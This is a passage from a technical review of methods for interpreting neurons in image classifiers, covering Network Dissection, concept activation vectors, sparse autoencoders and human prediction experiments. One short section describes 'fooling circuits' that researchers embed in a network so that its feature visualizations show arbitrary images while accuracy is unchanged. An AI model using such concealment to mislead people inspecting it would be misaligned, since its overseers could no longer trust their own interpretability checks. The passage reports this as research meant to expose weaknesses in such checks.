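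The error margin is the share of non-matching pictures on which a neuron fires. For the buffet neuron, it is 12.4 per cent at a threshold of 20 per cent of the maximum. Dalal and colleagues misread this as a measure of precision, concluding that at most about 12.4 per cent of the neuron's detections are wrong. If 100 of 10,000 pictures showed a buffet, the neuron would fire on at most 84 of those and on about 1,225 of the other 9,900, so roughly 94 per cent of its detections would be wrong.

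They also checked whether the margins held for 1,050 photographs from another collection, ADE20K. Of 132 combinations of label and threshold, 72 passed their statistical test. The buffet neuron's margin at the 20 per cent threshold rose from 12.4 to 25.8 per cent. The result of a follow-up test was highly significant, but the test included only the labels that had already passed.

### Random directions

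These tests take for granted that a single neuron is the right thing to label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned this in 2013. Researchers had been finding the images that maximise one neuron's activation in a network's last layer of features. Szegedy and colleagues gave every neuron $k$ in the layer a random weight $v_k$ instead, and looked for the images that maximise the weighted sum of the activations $a_k$:

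$$x^*=\underset{x}{\arg\max}\;\sum_k v_k\,a_k(x)$$

Such a set of weights is a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives an ordinary neuron. The sets of images for random directions looked just as coherent as those for single neurons, so the team concluded that the meaning seems to lie in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

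The images that excite a neuron may form a coherent set because of the layer as a whole, so their coherence is weaker evidence than people had thought that training assigned a property to that neuron. If a layer gives similar activations to all pictures of white flowers, any weighted sum of those activations that is high for one picture will be high for the others too.

But the result covers only the top images, judged by eye, in a late layer, so it doesn't show that neurons and random directions are interchangeable. Two directions with equally coherent top images can differ greatly in precision.

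*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the comparison with a numerical score. It rated how well each neuron's activations matched regions that people had outlined and named in photographs, then randomly rotated the activations, which replaced every neuron with a mixture of neurons. The rotation significantly reduced the number of matches, which would not have happened if meaningful directions were equally common everywhere in the space. For most concepts, the best single neuron also matched better than the best mixture. The neurons in that layer therefore matched concepts better than random directions did, at least for the concepts tested.

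Rectification may explain this. Without it, one could replace a layer's neurons with mixtures of them and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the mixing. The network's outputs would stay the same, so little in training would favor one arrangement over another. Rectification prevents the next layer from simply undoing the mixing because it sets each neuron's negative values to zero, and mixing changes which values are negative.

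Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, consider three neurons, whose weighted sums have eight possible combinations of positive and negative signs. In three of these, only one sum is positive, so after rectification a single neuron has to represent all the inputs in that group. They predicted that neurons that are often active alone would be easier to interpret, and found a significant correlation in that direction.

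If training favours sparse activations, it also favours neurons that each respond to one property over neurons that mix several. A neuron that responds to one rare property is inactive for most images, whereas a mixture of ten such neurons changes whenever any of the ten properties appears.

Vision transformers allow a rough test of the rectification argument, because some of their neurons have their own nonlinear step, while the running totals passed from one block to the next do not. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, scored descriptions of both kinds of unit by how well the descriptions predicted activations. In the last block, the average correlation was 0.35 for neurons with their own nonlinear step and 0.15 for the running totals. One block earlier, the gap was much smaller, at 0.31 and 0.26.

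### Polysemantic neurons

Even if neurons are better than random directions, a neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated properties. The neuron that Girshick and colleagues found responding to dog faces and arrays of dots may be an example. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that neurons in two fully connected layers near a network's output tended to respond to a variety of concepts. For one of them, the search for a synthesised image produced a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub, no matter where it started.

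*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a common explanation, that networks spread each property over several neurons. Researchers call it superposition when a layer represents more properties than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons output (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a car and (0.7, 0.7) for text. Labelling them separately gives "cats and text" and "cars and text". An activation of 0.7 in the first neuron could come from text or from a faint cat. The pair of activations distinguishes the two, so describing each neuron separately loses information. A faint cat beside a faint car also gives (0.7, 0.7), so the scheme works only if such combinations are rare.

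If properties lie along directions, a suitable method should find directions that are easier to label than neurons. Klindt and colleagues looked for such directions in an early stage of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They grouped images with similar activations into 256 clusters, the same as the number of neurons, and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. Their interpretability index is the average similarity, measured with another network, among the five images that activate a direction most. The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons.

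Some of that advantage comes from the method itself, because clustering selects images to which the layer responds alike, and these will often look alike. The gap between clusters and neurons also appeared in an untrained network, so it can't be a sign of properties that training has put into superposition. Colour predicted activations best in the untrained network, but object categories did better after training.

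Klindt and colleagues also added the activations of every pair of neurons. Most sums had a lower index than the better neuron of the pair, but a fair number had a higher one. This fits with the rotation experiment. Random mixtures of neurons are usually harder to interpret than the neurons themselves, but carefully chosen mixtures can be easier.

A label for a direction may hold only over part of the direction's range. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that scaling up a layer's activations can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so the same direction can have a different effect on the network at different scales.

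### What people can predict from exciting images

A useful set of images that excite a neuron should let a person predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with neurons from InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that hardly excited it. These examples were either photographs or synthesised images. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the neuron more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

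The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with synthesised images and 92 per cent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. In a further experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 91 per cent for photographs and 72 per cent for synthesised images. When participants saw just one image that excited the neuron, as in many publications, they were right 73 per cent of the time with a photograph and 64 per cent with a synthesised image. Experts did no better than laypeople. Neurons that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

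The photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to know how a neuron behaves on natural inputs. A larger limitation is that the two test images came from opposite ends of the neuron's range. The "vertical edge" label with a precision of 0.23 would do very well on this test, because the most exciting photograph has a vertical edge, the least exciting one doesn't, and the 300 moderate false positives never appear. A score of 92 per cent therefore shows that people can distinguish the images that excite a neuron most from those that excite it least, which is less than the label implies.

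In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made the task harder. Advocates of synthesised images argue that they isolate what activates a neuron, such as a dog's eye rather than its whole face, whereas photographs nearly always show both. If so, people who have seen the synthesised images should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the neuron's activation.

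The team took a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90×90 pixels over part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the neuron more. Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants, and the two lead researchers also took the test as experts.

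| Images shown beforehand | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs or other alternatives | 66–67% |
| None, always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |

The abstract gives 68 per cent for synthesised images. The images helped a little, but the synthesised ones had no significant advantage over the others. The experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so carelessness among the online participants can't explain the low scores. Results varied a lot between neurons. People did well with a late-layer neuron that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored below chance with one from an earlier layer.

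A square of fixed size may cover only part of what activates a neuron. Still, the drop from 92 to 67 per cent with photographs suggests that people often recognise the kind of picture a neuron responds to without knowing which part of it matters. The two figures come from different tasks and participants, so the size of the drop means little.

Both experiments used networks from the mid-2010s. In 2023, Zimmermann and two colleagues compared several image models using the earlier task, in which people choose between two whole photographs. Klindt and colleagues put the cost of that study at 12,000 dollars. The study's main result is its title, *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models*. According to Oikarinen and Weng, the study also found that people often understand a neuron's highest activations, but that the task quickly becomes difficult when the images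 come from a larger part of the neuron's activation range.

Klindt and colleagues tried to replace the human participants with a program that picks whichever photograph looks more like the exciting images. Its choices matched people's moderately well for early layers of a ResNet50. Its accuracy for both neurons and cluster directions also fell as the test images' activations got closer to the middle of the range.

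### Visualizations made to mislead

Researchers can also deliberately falsify a synthesised image. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues embedded a "fooling circuit" in an image classifier. They could then make the synthesised images for its neurons show whatever they wanted, such as the Mona Lisa or the image for an unrelated neuron, without changing the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

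This is possible because accuracy depends only on how the network treats photographs. The search for a synthesised image starts from noise and passes through pictures unlike any photograph, so a neuron can behave differently on those pictures than on photographs. Someone who inspected only the synthesised images would describe behaviour that never occurs in use.

Such a manipulation requires access to the network, and there is no need to suspect one in InceptionV1. Even in ordinary networks, though, the accuracy of a synthesised image depends on the neuron treating synthetic and natural inputs alike, which researchers have to check separately. Photographs aren't a complete safeguard either. Oikarinen and Weng cite two papers from the same year, one of which they co-wrote, in which researchers manipulated explanations based on a neuron's highest activations.

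### Simulating activations from a description

If most of a neuron's effect came from its most exciting images, a label that fitted only those would be good enough. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of the effect they account for. They zeroed each neuron of a ResNet-50 in turn and calculated its impact $I_k$ on every image in ImageNet's validation set. The impact combines the change in accuracy with the change in cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of a classifier's error. After sorting the $N$ images by the neuron's average activation, they computed the share of impact that comes from the top fraction β:

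$$\mathrm{TI}_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i\le \beta N}|I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i\le N}|I_k(x_{(i)})|}$$

If all images mattered equally, this share would be β itself.

| Most exciting images included | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

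One popular labelling program uses fifteen images. These account for about a third of a per cent of the impact of a neuron in a late layer, and even less in the first layer, where the impact is spread almost evenly over all photographs, as expected of edge detectors.

To test a label over the whole range, Oikarinen and Weng use simulation, which researchers had developed for language models. A separate model, trained to match images with text, estimates the probability that each concept $c_i$ in a description is present in an image $x$. The simulated activation is

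$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

where the weights $w_i$ belong to the description. A one-word label has a single concept with a weight of 1. The test then compares $s(x)$ with the real activations on images that played no part in writing the description.

For the last stage of the ResNet-50, labels from three earlier programs had average correlations between 0.09 and 0.19 with the real activations. Descriptions that combined up to ten weighted concepts reached 0.38, which still explains only about 14 per cent of the variation. Single labels do badly because a neuron can respond to more than one kind of image. For example, one neuron's highest activations come from snow and skiing, but lower ones come from dog-like animals, which the programs that looked only at the top images missed.

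In a stricter version of the test, the simulated activations replace the real ones inside the network. The score is 1 if the network's loss stays the same on every image and 0 if the simulation is no better than substituting the neuron's average activation. The earlier labels scored about 0.02 or less, and the weighted descriptions scored 0.07. So the labels preserve very little of what the rest of the network gets from these neurons.

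Oikarinen and Weng consider three possible causes of the low scores: the neurons have no simple explanation, the descriptions are poor, or the simulator is poor. They suspect that the neurons are a large part of the problem. The simulator matters too, because switching to a weaker one lowered the score of the best descriptions from 0.38 to 0.30.

Scores were lower still in the early stages. Single labels from the three programs scored only 0.03 to 0.07 in the first stage after the initial layer. The simulator judges a whole photograph, and almost every photograph contains a vertical edge, so these scores do not show that "vertical edge" is a worse label than "snow". A fair test of an early neuron would have to judge each photograph patch by patch.

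### Labels for first-layer neurons

For a first-layer neuron, there is a better simulator than a text-matching model. Suppose a label claims that a neuron with filter $w$ behaves like an ideal Gabor filter $g$. If $C$ is the table of pixel covariances for the patches in question, the correlation between the real and the simulated weighted sums is

$$\rho=\frac{w^\top C\,g}{\sqrt{(w^\top C\,w)\,(g^\top C\,g)}}$$

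This measure covers the neuron's whole range before rectification and needs no human judge. On white noise, $C$ weights all pixels equally, so ρ is essentially the correlation between the two grids of weights. Photographs vary mostly in coarse patterns, so $C$ gives those patterns more influence. A Gabor function that misses only fine irregularities in a filter will therefore predict activations on photographs better than the comparison of weights suggests. Bertoni, Citti and Sarti found an average match of 72 per cent for an ordinary network, which may therefore understate how well the Gabor description works.

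The random-directions objection also loses much of its force here. Before rectification, a weighted sum of first-layer neurons is just another filter,

$$\sum_k v_k\,(w_k\cdot p)=\Big(\sum_k v_k w_k\Big)\cdot p$$

so one can print it beside the originals. Adding many Gabor filters with different angles and spacings generally gives a jumble, and the difference from a striped filter is plain without any exciting images. Fooling circuits are no threat either, because a first-layer neuron has no earlier layers in which to hide one, and the search for its best image simply returns the filter. The human experiments have little bearing on these neurons, since both of those on InceptionV1 drew their neurons from modules that begin at its fourth layer.

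The objection about precision does apply to the first layer. The weights show exactly what the neuron computes, but the label "vertical edge" is still inaccurate, because the 3×3 filter also responds to diagonal edges.

Labelling neurons one at a time loses information. Suppose a vertical-edge neuron responds with $s\cos\varphi$ to an edge of contrast $s$ tilted by $\varphi$ from vertical, and a horizontal-edge neuron responds with $s\sin\varphi$. An activation of 2.6 in the first neuron could mean a vertical edge of contrast 2.6 or a tilted edge of higher contrast. If the second neuron's activation is 1.5, then $\tan\varphi = 1.5/2.6 \approx 0.58$, so the tilt is about 30° and the contrast is about 3. Neither neuron alone specifies the angle, although both are orientation-selective.

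Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, looked for the properties that a whole layer encodes. They collected activations from a million ImageNet images, used independent component analysis to find the main directions in them, and synthesised a series of images along each direction. They checked the method on 28 artificial Gabor filters with known angles, spacings and phases. It recovered all three properties, whereas principal component analysis missed the angle. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, independent component analysis found spacing, angle, phase and four kinds of colour contrast.

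The researchers found everything they had hoped to find, and they had based that list on Olah and colleagues' hand-sorting of the same network. They also judged by eye what changed along each series of images, and they acknowledge that people are more likely to notice a change they already have in mind. The artificial filters show that the method can recover orientation where it is present. To show that it doesn't find orientation where it is absent, someone would have to mix in series from a layer without orientation tuning and keep the viewers from knowing which were which.

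## From informal matching to formal concept-based methods

In informal matching, a person looks at the images that excite a neuron and then thinks of a word for what it detects. Formal concept-based methods start with the concept, which researchers define by example data, such as photographs in which people have outlined every cat. They then calculate how well a neuron, or some other part of the network, matches the data, and compare this score with a fixed threshold or with the score of a random alternative. Two people who use the same network, data and threshold will get the same answer. They can also find that the neuron matches nothing, which seldom happens when a person tries to name a neuron from nine pictures.

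### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored neurons against 1,197 visual concepts from Broden, a collection they had assembled from five image datasets. Broden covers scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, people had marked the exact pixels that belong to the concept. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images, and a program assigned each pixel one of eleven colour names.

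The method treats each neuron as if its job were to outline a concept:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the outlines, filling in values between positions, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
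4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels $M$ with the outlined pixels $L$ by computing the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|}$$

The sums run over all images that have labels of the same kind as the concept. Suppose a neuron is active on 200 pixels, the concept covers 300, and the two overlap on 100. The union has 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. This is lower than both precision (100/200) and recall (100/300) because the denominator of the IoU includes both false positives and misses.

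A neuron counts as a detector if its highest IoU with any concept is above 0.04, and that concept becomes its label. This cutoff is lenient. If a neuron had 200 active pixels, a concept covered 300, and only 20 overlapped, the IoU would be 20/480 = 0.042, and the neuron would pass with nine-tenths of its active pixels outside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. The choice of cutoff therefore matters little when comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence for any particular label.

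The 0.5 per cent threshold also rules out matches to common properties. If a colour covers 20 per cent of all pixels, a neuron that is active only on that colour has an IoU of at most about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, which is too low to pass. The same problem would affect an early neuron that responds to something found in nearly every photograph.

### Counts by layer

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on the version of AlexNet trained on scenes, whose neurons online workers had already named. New workers saw 15 image patches that strongly excited a neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version of the work, breaks the results down by type of concept. The last two columns of the table cover only neurons for which people had found a valid description.

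| Layer | Neurons with a valid human description | Colour | Texture | Object | Approval of human descriptions | Approval of Network Dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

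The first layer, which researchers usually consider the easiest to understand, has the worst automatic labels. Approval was only 26 per cent for its texture neurons. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colours and textures can describe only a minority of these neurons. Even the 71 per cent approval in the fifth layer offers limited reassurance, because the workers saw only images from the top of each neuron's range and so checked the formal scores by the same informal procedure as before.

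### Edge angles and the concept set

None of Broden's six categories covers edges or their angles. Bau and colleagues required every concept to correspond to an English word, and they merged labels that differed only by a position word such as "left" or "top", so a pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat" and "leg". This makes sense for objects, but it removes the kind of distinction that matters for orientation.

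The closest concepts are textures such as "striped", which apply whichever way the stripes run. Suppose a collection's striped images are spread evenly over all angles, and a neuron fires only for stripes within 20° of vertical. It can fire on at most 40/180 = 22 per cent of them, so even ignoring the activation threshold, its IoU can't exceed 0.22. A neuron that fires for stripes at any angle could reach 1. Sharper orientation tuning lowers the score for the only concept that comes close to describing the neuron.

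People had labeled a fourth-layer neuron in the scene network "horizontal lines", and Network Dissection labeled it "crosswalk". Both labels may fit the images that excite the neuron, because a crosswalk is a set of parallel stripes, but only the human label includes an orientation.

The team that sorted InceptionV1's early neurons by hand found more cases like this in the fifth layer. Many neurons that looked like curve, boundary or eye detectors weakly matched something else, often an object that such an early layer could hardly recognise. One neuron matched "cat" best but appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

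A neuron that detects left-pointing whiskers could be labeled "cat". Suppose it is active on 200 pixels, of which 180 are whiskers, and the cats in the images cover 3,000 pixels. The IoU for "cat" is 180/(200 + 3,000 − 180) = 0.06, which is above the cutoff, and Broden has no concept for left-pointing whiskers that could score higher. Bau and colleagues warned that a neuron would score badly if its concept was missing from the data, but this neuron can pass with the wrong label, which is harder to notice than a low score.

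However, the label "left-pointing whiskers" is also a judgement made by eye. Mirrored photographs of cats would be a good test, because the neuron's activation should change if it responds to left-pointing whiskers but stay the same if it responds to cats.

### What scoring made possible

Unlike sorting by hand, Network Dissection doesn't require a person to inspect each neuron once the concept data exist, so researchers could compare whole networks. The longer paper ranks five designs by the number of different concepts that their last convolutional layers detect, with ResNet first and AlexNet last. Retraining AlexNet from different random weights gave similar counts.

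Some results would have been hard to get by looking at pictures. A network trained to colour in grey photographs, and so never given colour as input, had almost no colour detectors. This is a useful check, because a method that found many there would have been unreliable. Randomly rotating the activations of AlexNet's fifth layer reduced the number of different concepts its neurons detected by 80 per cent. Yet when the team retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it. So the score measures how concepts line up with individual neurons, not how much information the layer contains.

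Feucht and Bau describe a later version of the method that uses outlines from a segmentation program instead of human ones. It lowers the activation threshold to mark the top 1 per cent of positions instead of the top 0.5 per cent. The method also removes neurons to test whether their labels predict the loss of accuracy. Removing one "snow" neuron from a scene classifier lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10 per cent. People still choose the concepts and both thresholds, and the segmentation program learned from outlines drawn by people.

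### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user supply the concept. Someone who wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras collects photographs of striped things, perhaps only 30, and follows these steps:

1. Run the striped photographs and a set of random images through the network, and record all the activations in one layer.
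2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector $v$ has length 1 and points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the striped side.
3. For each photograph $x$ of a zebra, compute the directional derivative

$$S(x)=\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v$$

where $a(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h$ is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of them.

4. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra photographs with $S(x)>0$.
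5. Repeat with new random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the mean score differs from 0.5.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and a gradient of $(2,-1)$ for one photograph. Then $S=1.2-0.8=0.4$, so moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score. A derivative of 0.0004 would count just as much, because the TCAV score uses only its sign.

The last step is necessary because any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. In one of InceptionV1's middle layers, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but its scores weren't consistent enough to pass the test. Among the vectors that did pass, "striped" always ranked as the most important texture concept.

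With 500 repetitions, a mean score only slightly above 0.5 can pass the test. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean is 0.1/√500 ≈ 0.0045, so a mean of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The repetitions also change only the random images, so they don't show whether another person's photographs of stripes would give the same result.

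Kim and colleagues also tested the method on networks for which they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained the networks on pictures with printed captions, some of which were wrong, and measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. This accuracy indicated whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, and TCAV scores closely matched it. When 50 people judged the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, they were right 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

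### Stripes at a particular angle

Since users define the concepts, nothing prevents them from collecting photographs of vertical stripes. But the result depends on the images they compare these with. Suppose a layer has three neurons, for vertical stripes, horizontal stripes and stripes at any angle. Their activations are (1, 0, 3) for vertical stripes, (0, 1, 3) for horizontal ones and (0, 0, 0) for random images. A simple classifier might use the difference between the average activations of the two sets:

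| Comparison images | Direction before rescaling | Vertical stripes score | Horizontal stripes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (1, 0, 3) | 10 | 9 |
| Horizontal stripes | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | −1 |

A "vertical stripes" vector trained against random images mostly represents stripes in general. Training it against horizontal stripes instead isolates the angle. Kim and colleagues make this kind of comparison with relative vectors, which they train on two related concepts, but the user has to realise that the comparison is needed.

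In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) also found that testing a single layer can lead to a conclusion that another layer contradicts. In a ResNet-50, linear classifiers recognised stripes with more than 96 per cent accuracy in every layer tested. But based on TCAV scores, stripes seemed to favour "tiger" and "leopard" in the penultimate convolutional layer, while neither category seemed sensitive to stripes in earlier layers.

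They also trained networks on artificial images in which every red shape was a triangle. "Red" then got a high score for the category "striped triangles", although the network probably didn't use red, since it classified every striped triangle correctly whatever its colour. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar because the two properties occurred together. The vector for vertical stripes could easily become similar to those for tree trunks or fences for the same reason.

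Position is also a problem, because the vector has a separate entry for each neuron at each position. When Nicolson and colleagues put all the example stripes on the left of the image, they got a vector for stripes on the left. In AlexNet's first layer, a vector would have 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 entries, and a few dozen photographs would leave nearly all of them undetermined. The earliest InceptionV1 layer that Kim and colleagues plotted was the fourth. The method is better suited to testing whether stripes affect a decision than to finding out what an early neuron computes.

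### Sparse autoencoders on early vision

Both methods require somebody to think of the concept first. Sparse autoencoders find directions in a layer's activations without any concept data, and people name the directions afterwards. Researchers look beyond individual neurons partly because so many are polysemantic. *ESSI* (2026), which proposes a way to search for the features that sparse autoencoders find, calls the Gabor filters in InceptionV1's early layers a lucky exception.

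In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. Each one approximates the activations $a$ at a position as

$$a\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. This is the same idea as Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, with activations in place of pixels. The number of features ranged from twice the number of neurons in the first layer to eight times in the fourth and fifth.

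The known curve detectors in the fifth layer don't cover some angles. Gorton measured how the features responded to the same kind of drawn curves that researchers had used to test those neurons. Some features closely matched the neurons, and others responded to curves at several of the missing angles. So the layer responds to curves at those angles too, through combinations of neurons that nobody would have found by looking at neurons one at a time.

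Another fifth-layer neuron responded to curves at two very different angles. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. Suspecting that the third was an error, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. The double feature weakened and the two single ones strengthened. This supports the suspicion, but it also means the number of properties a neuron seems to combine depends partly on a penalty the researcher chooses.

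Gorton chose photographs at random from ten levels of each feature's activation, which avoids the main weakness of naming features from only the images that activate them most. The names still came from looking at pictures. Gorton presents the features as probably representative examples, but doesn't try to show this systematically.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) offers a different view of the gaps. It concludes that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from a single continuous "curve manifold". Roughly, as a curve rotates through a full circle, the layer's activations trace out a continuous path, and each detector responds to one stretch of it. If that is right, the layer may have no natural number of curve detectors, and an autoencoder with more features may simply divide the path more finely.

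The method groups directions into blocks. The overall size of a block's activity indicates that a property is present, and the pattern within the block gives the property's value. A vertical-edge neuron and a horizontal-edge neuron work like a block of two, in which the overall size of their activity gives the edge's contrast and the ratio of their activations gives its tilt. For a property like orientation, blocks seem a more natural description than a list of separate detectors.

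Fel and colleagues tested three versions of their method on artificial data whose underlying shapes they knew. The versions recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Because they generated the data under the method's assumptions, the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for InceptionV1. People also still have to decide what each block represents.

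### Automatic labels for vision transformers

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in all 12 blocks of four vision transformers. They used CLIP-Dissect, a program by Oikarinen and Weng that doesn't need outlined images. CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 images. CLIP-Dissect then labels each neuron with the word that best matches the images that activate it most.

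Colours were the largest group of labels in the first block and almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks, and objects, animals and plants became dominant later. The early blocks also had fewer distinct labels. In the first block of one network, 19 neurons were labelled "green". A ResNet50 showed much the same progression, although its design, unlike a transformer's, restricts early neurons to small regions of the image.

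The method may overstate how much early layers encode colours and textures, because it is poorly suited to describing edges. Its vocabulary consists of single words, and none of the categories into which the researchers sorted the labels is for edges, lines or angles. CLIP also judges whole images, so it has the same difficulty with edges as the simulator that Oikarinen and Weng used. A neuron tuned to vertical edges would probably get the name of a colour or texture that its top images happen to share, or else a low score.

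Dorszewski and colleagues kept only neurons that scored above the average for their layer, which left roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 in each block. They acknowledge that this hides any difference between layers in how easy their neurons are to name. The filter could also remove many orientation-selective neurons from the early blocks, and the results would not show that it had.

Mohan and colleagues found good evidence that such units exist. When they showed gratings to transformers trained in several of the same ways, orientation-selective features were most common in the early layers. The two results don't conflict, because a unit can respond to both colour and angle, and the two teams examined different units. But someone with only the automatic labels would not have suspected any orientation tuning.

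The word list and the categories still depend on human judgement. The researchers sorted 1,450 words into groups with the help of two chatbots, corrected the results by hand, and put ambiguous words in whichever group seemed most appropriate. They expect their main conclusions to hold if the words are sorted differently, which is plausible for the shift from colours to objects. Sorting the words differently wouldn't help with orientation, because the list contains hardly any words for it.

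### Scoring orientation directly

Orientation is easier to score as an angle than as a word. Besides testing individual units, Mohan and colleagues measured how well a whole layer's activations reflect the angles of gratings. For each pair of gratings, they computed the difference between the activations and the difference between the angles,

$$D_{ij}^{\text{act}}=1-\frac{a_i\cdot a_j}{\|a_i\|\,\|a_j\|},\qquad D_{ij}^{\text{orient}}=\frac{\Delta\theta_{ij}}{90^\circ}$$

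where $\Delta\theta_{ij}$ is the smaller angle between the two sets of stripes. Gratings at 10° and 170° are only 20° apart, so their orientation difference is 0.22. The score is the correlation between the two measures over all pairs. It is high if gratings at similar angles produce similar activations and gratings at very different angles don't.

In most of the transformers, the score rose and then fell with depth. It stayed high until about 60 per cent of the way through the DINO networks but collapsed about 10 per cent of the way through AIMv2. In MAE, it was still rising at the last layer. Larger and smaller versions of the same network mostly had nearly identical curves, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one network.

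Other recent work also scores whole layers against properties chosen in advance. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) labelled 900 images for three low-level features, one of which separates smooth images from rough ones. In the early layers of every model, more than 48 per cent of an image's nearest neighbours (the images with the most similar activations) shared one of its low-level categories. This share fell in the later layers of networks trained to classify, while DINOv2 stayed sensitive to these features until late in the network. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained networks arranged images by the orientation of their lines, most clearly in their early layers, but untrained networks didn't.

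These scores avoid the vocabulary problem, but they can't confirm the label given to an individual neuron. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change Mohan and colleagues' correlation, whereas it removed most of the matches in Network Dissection.
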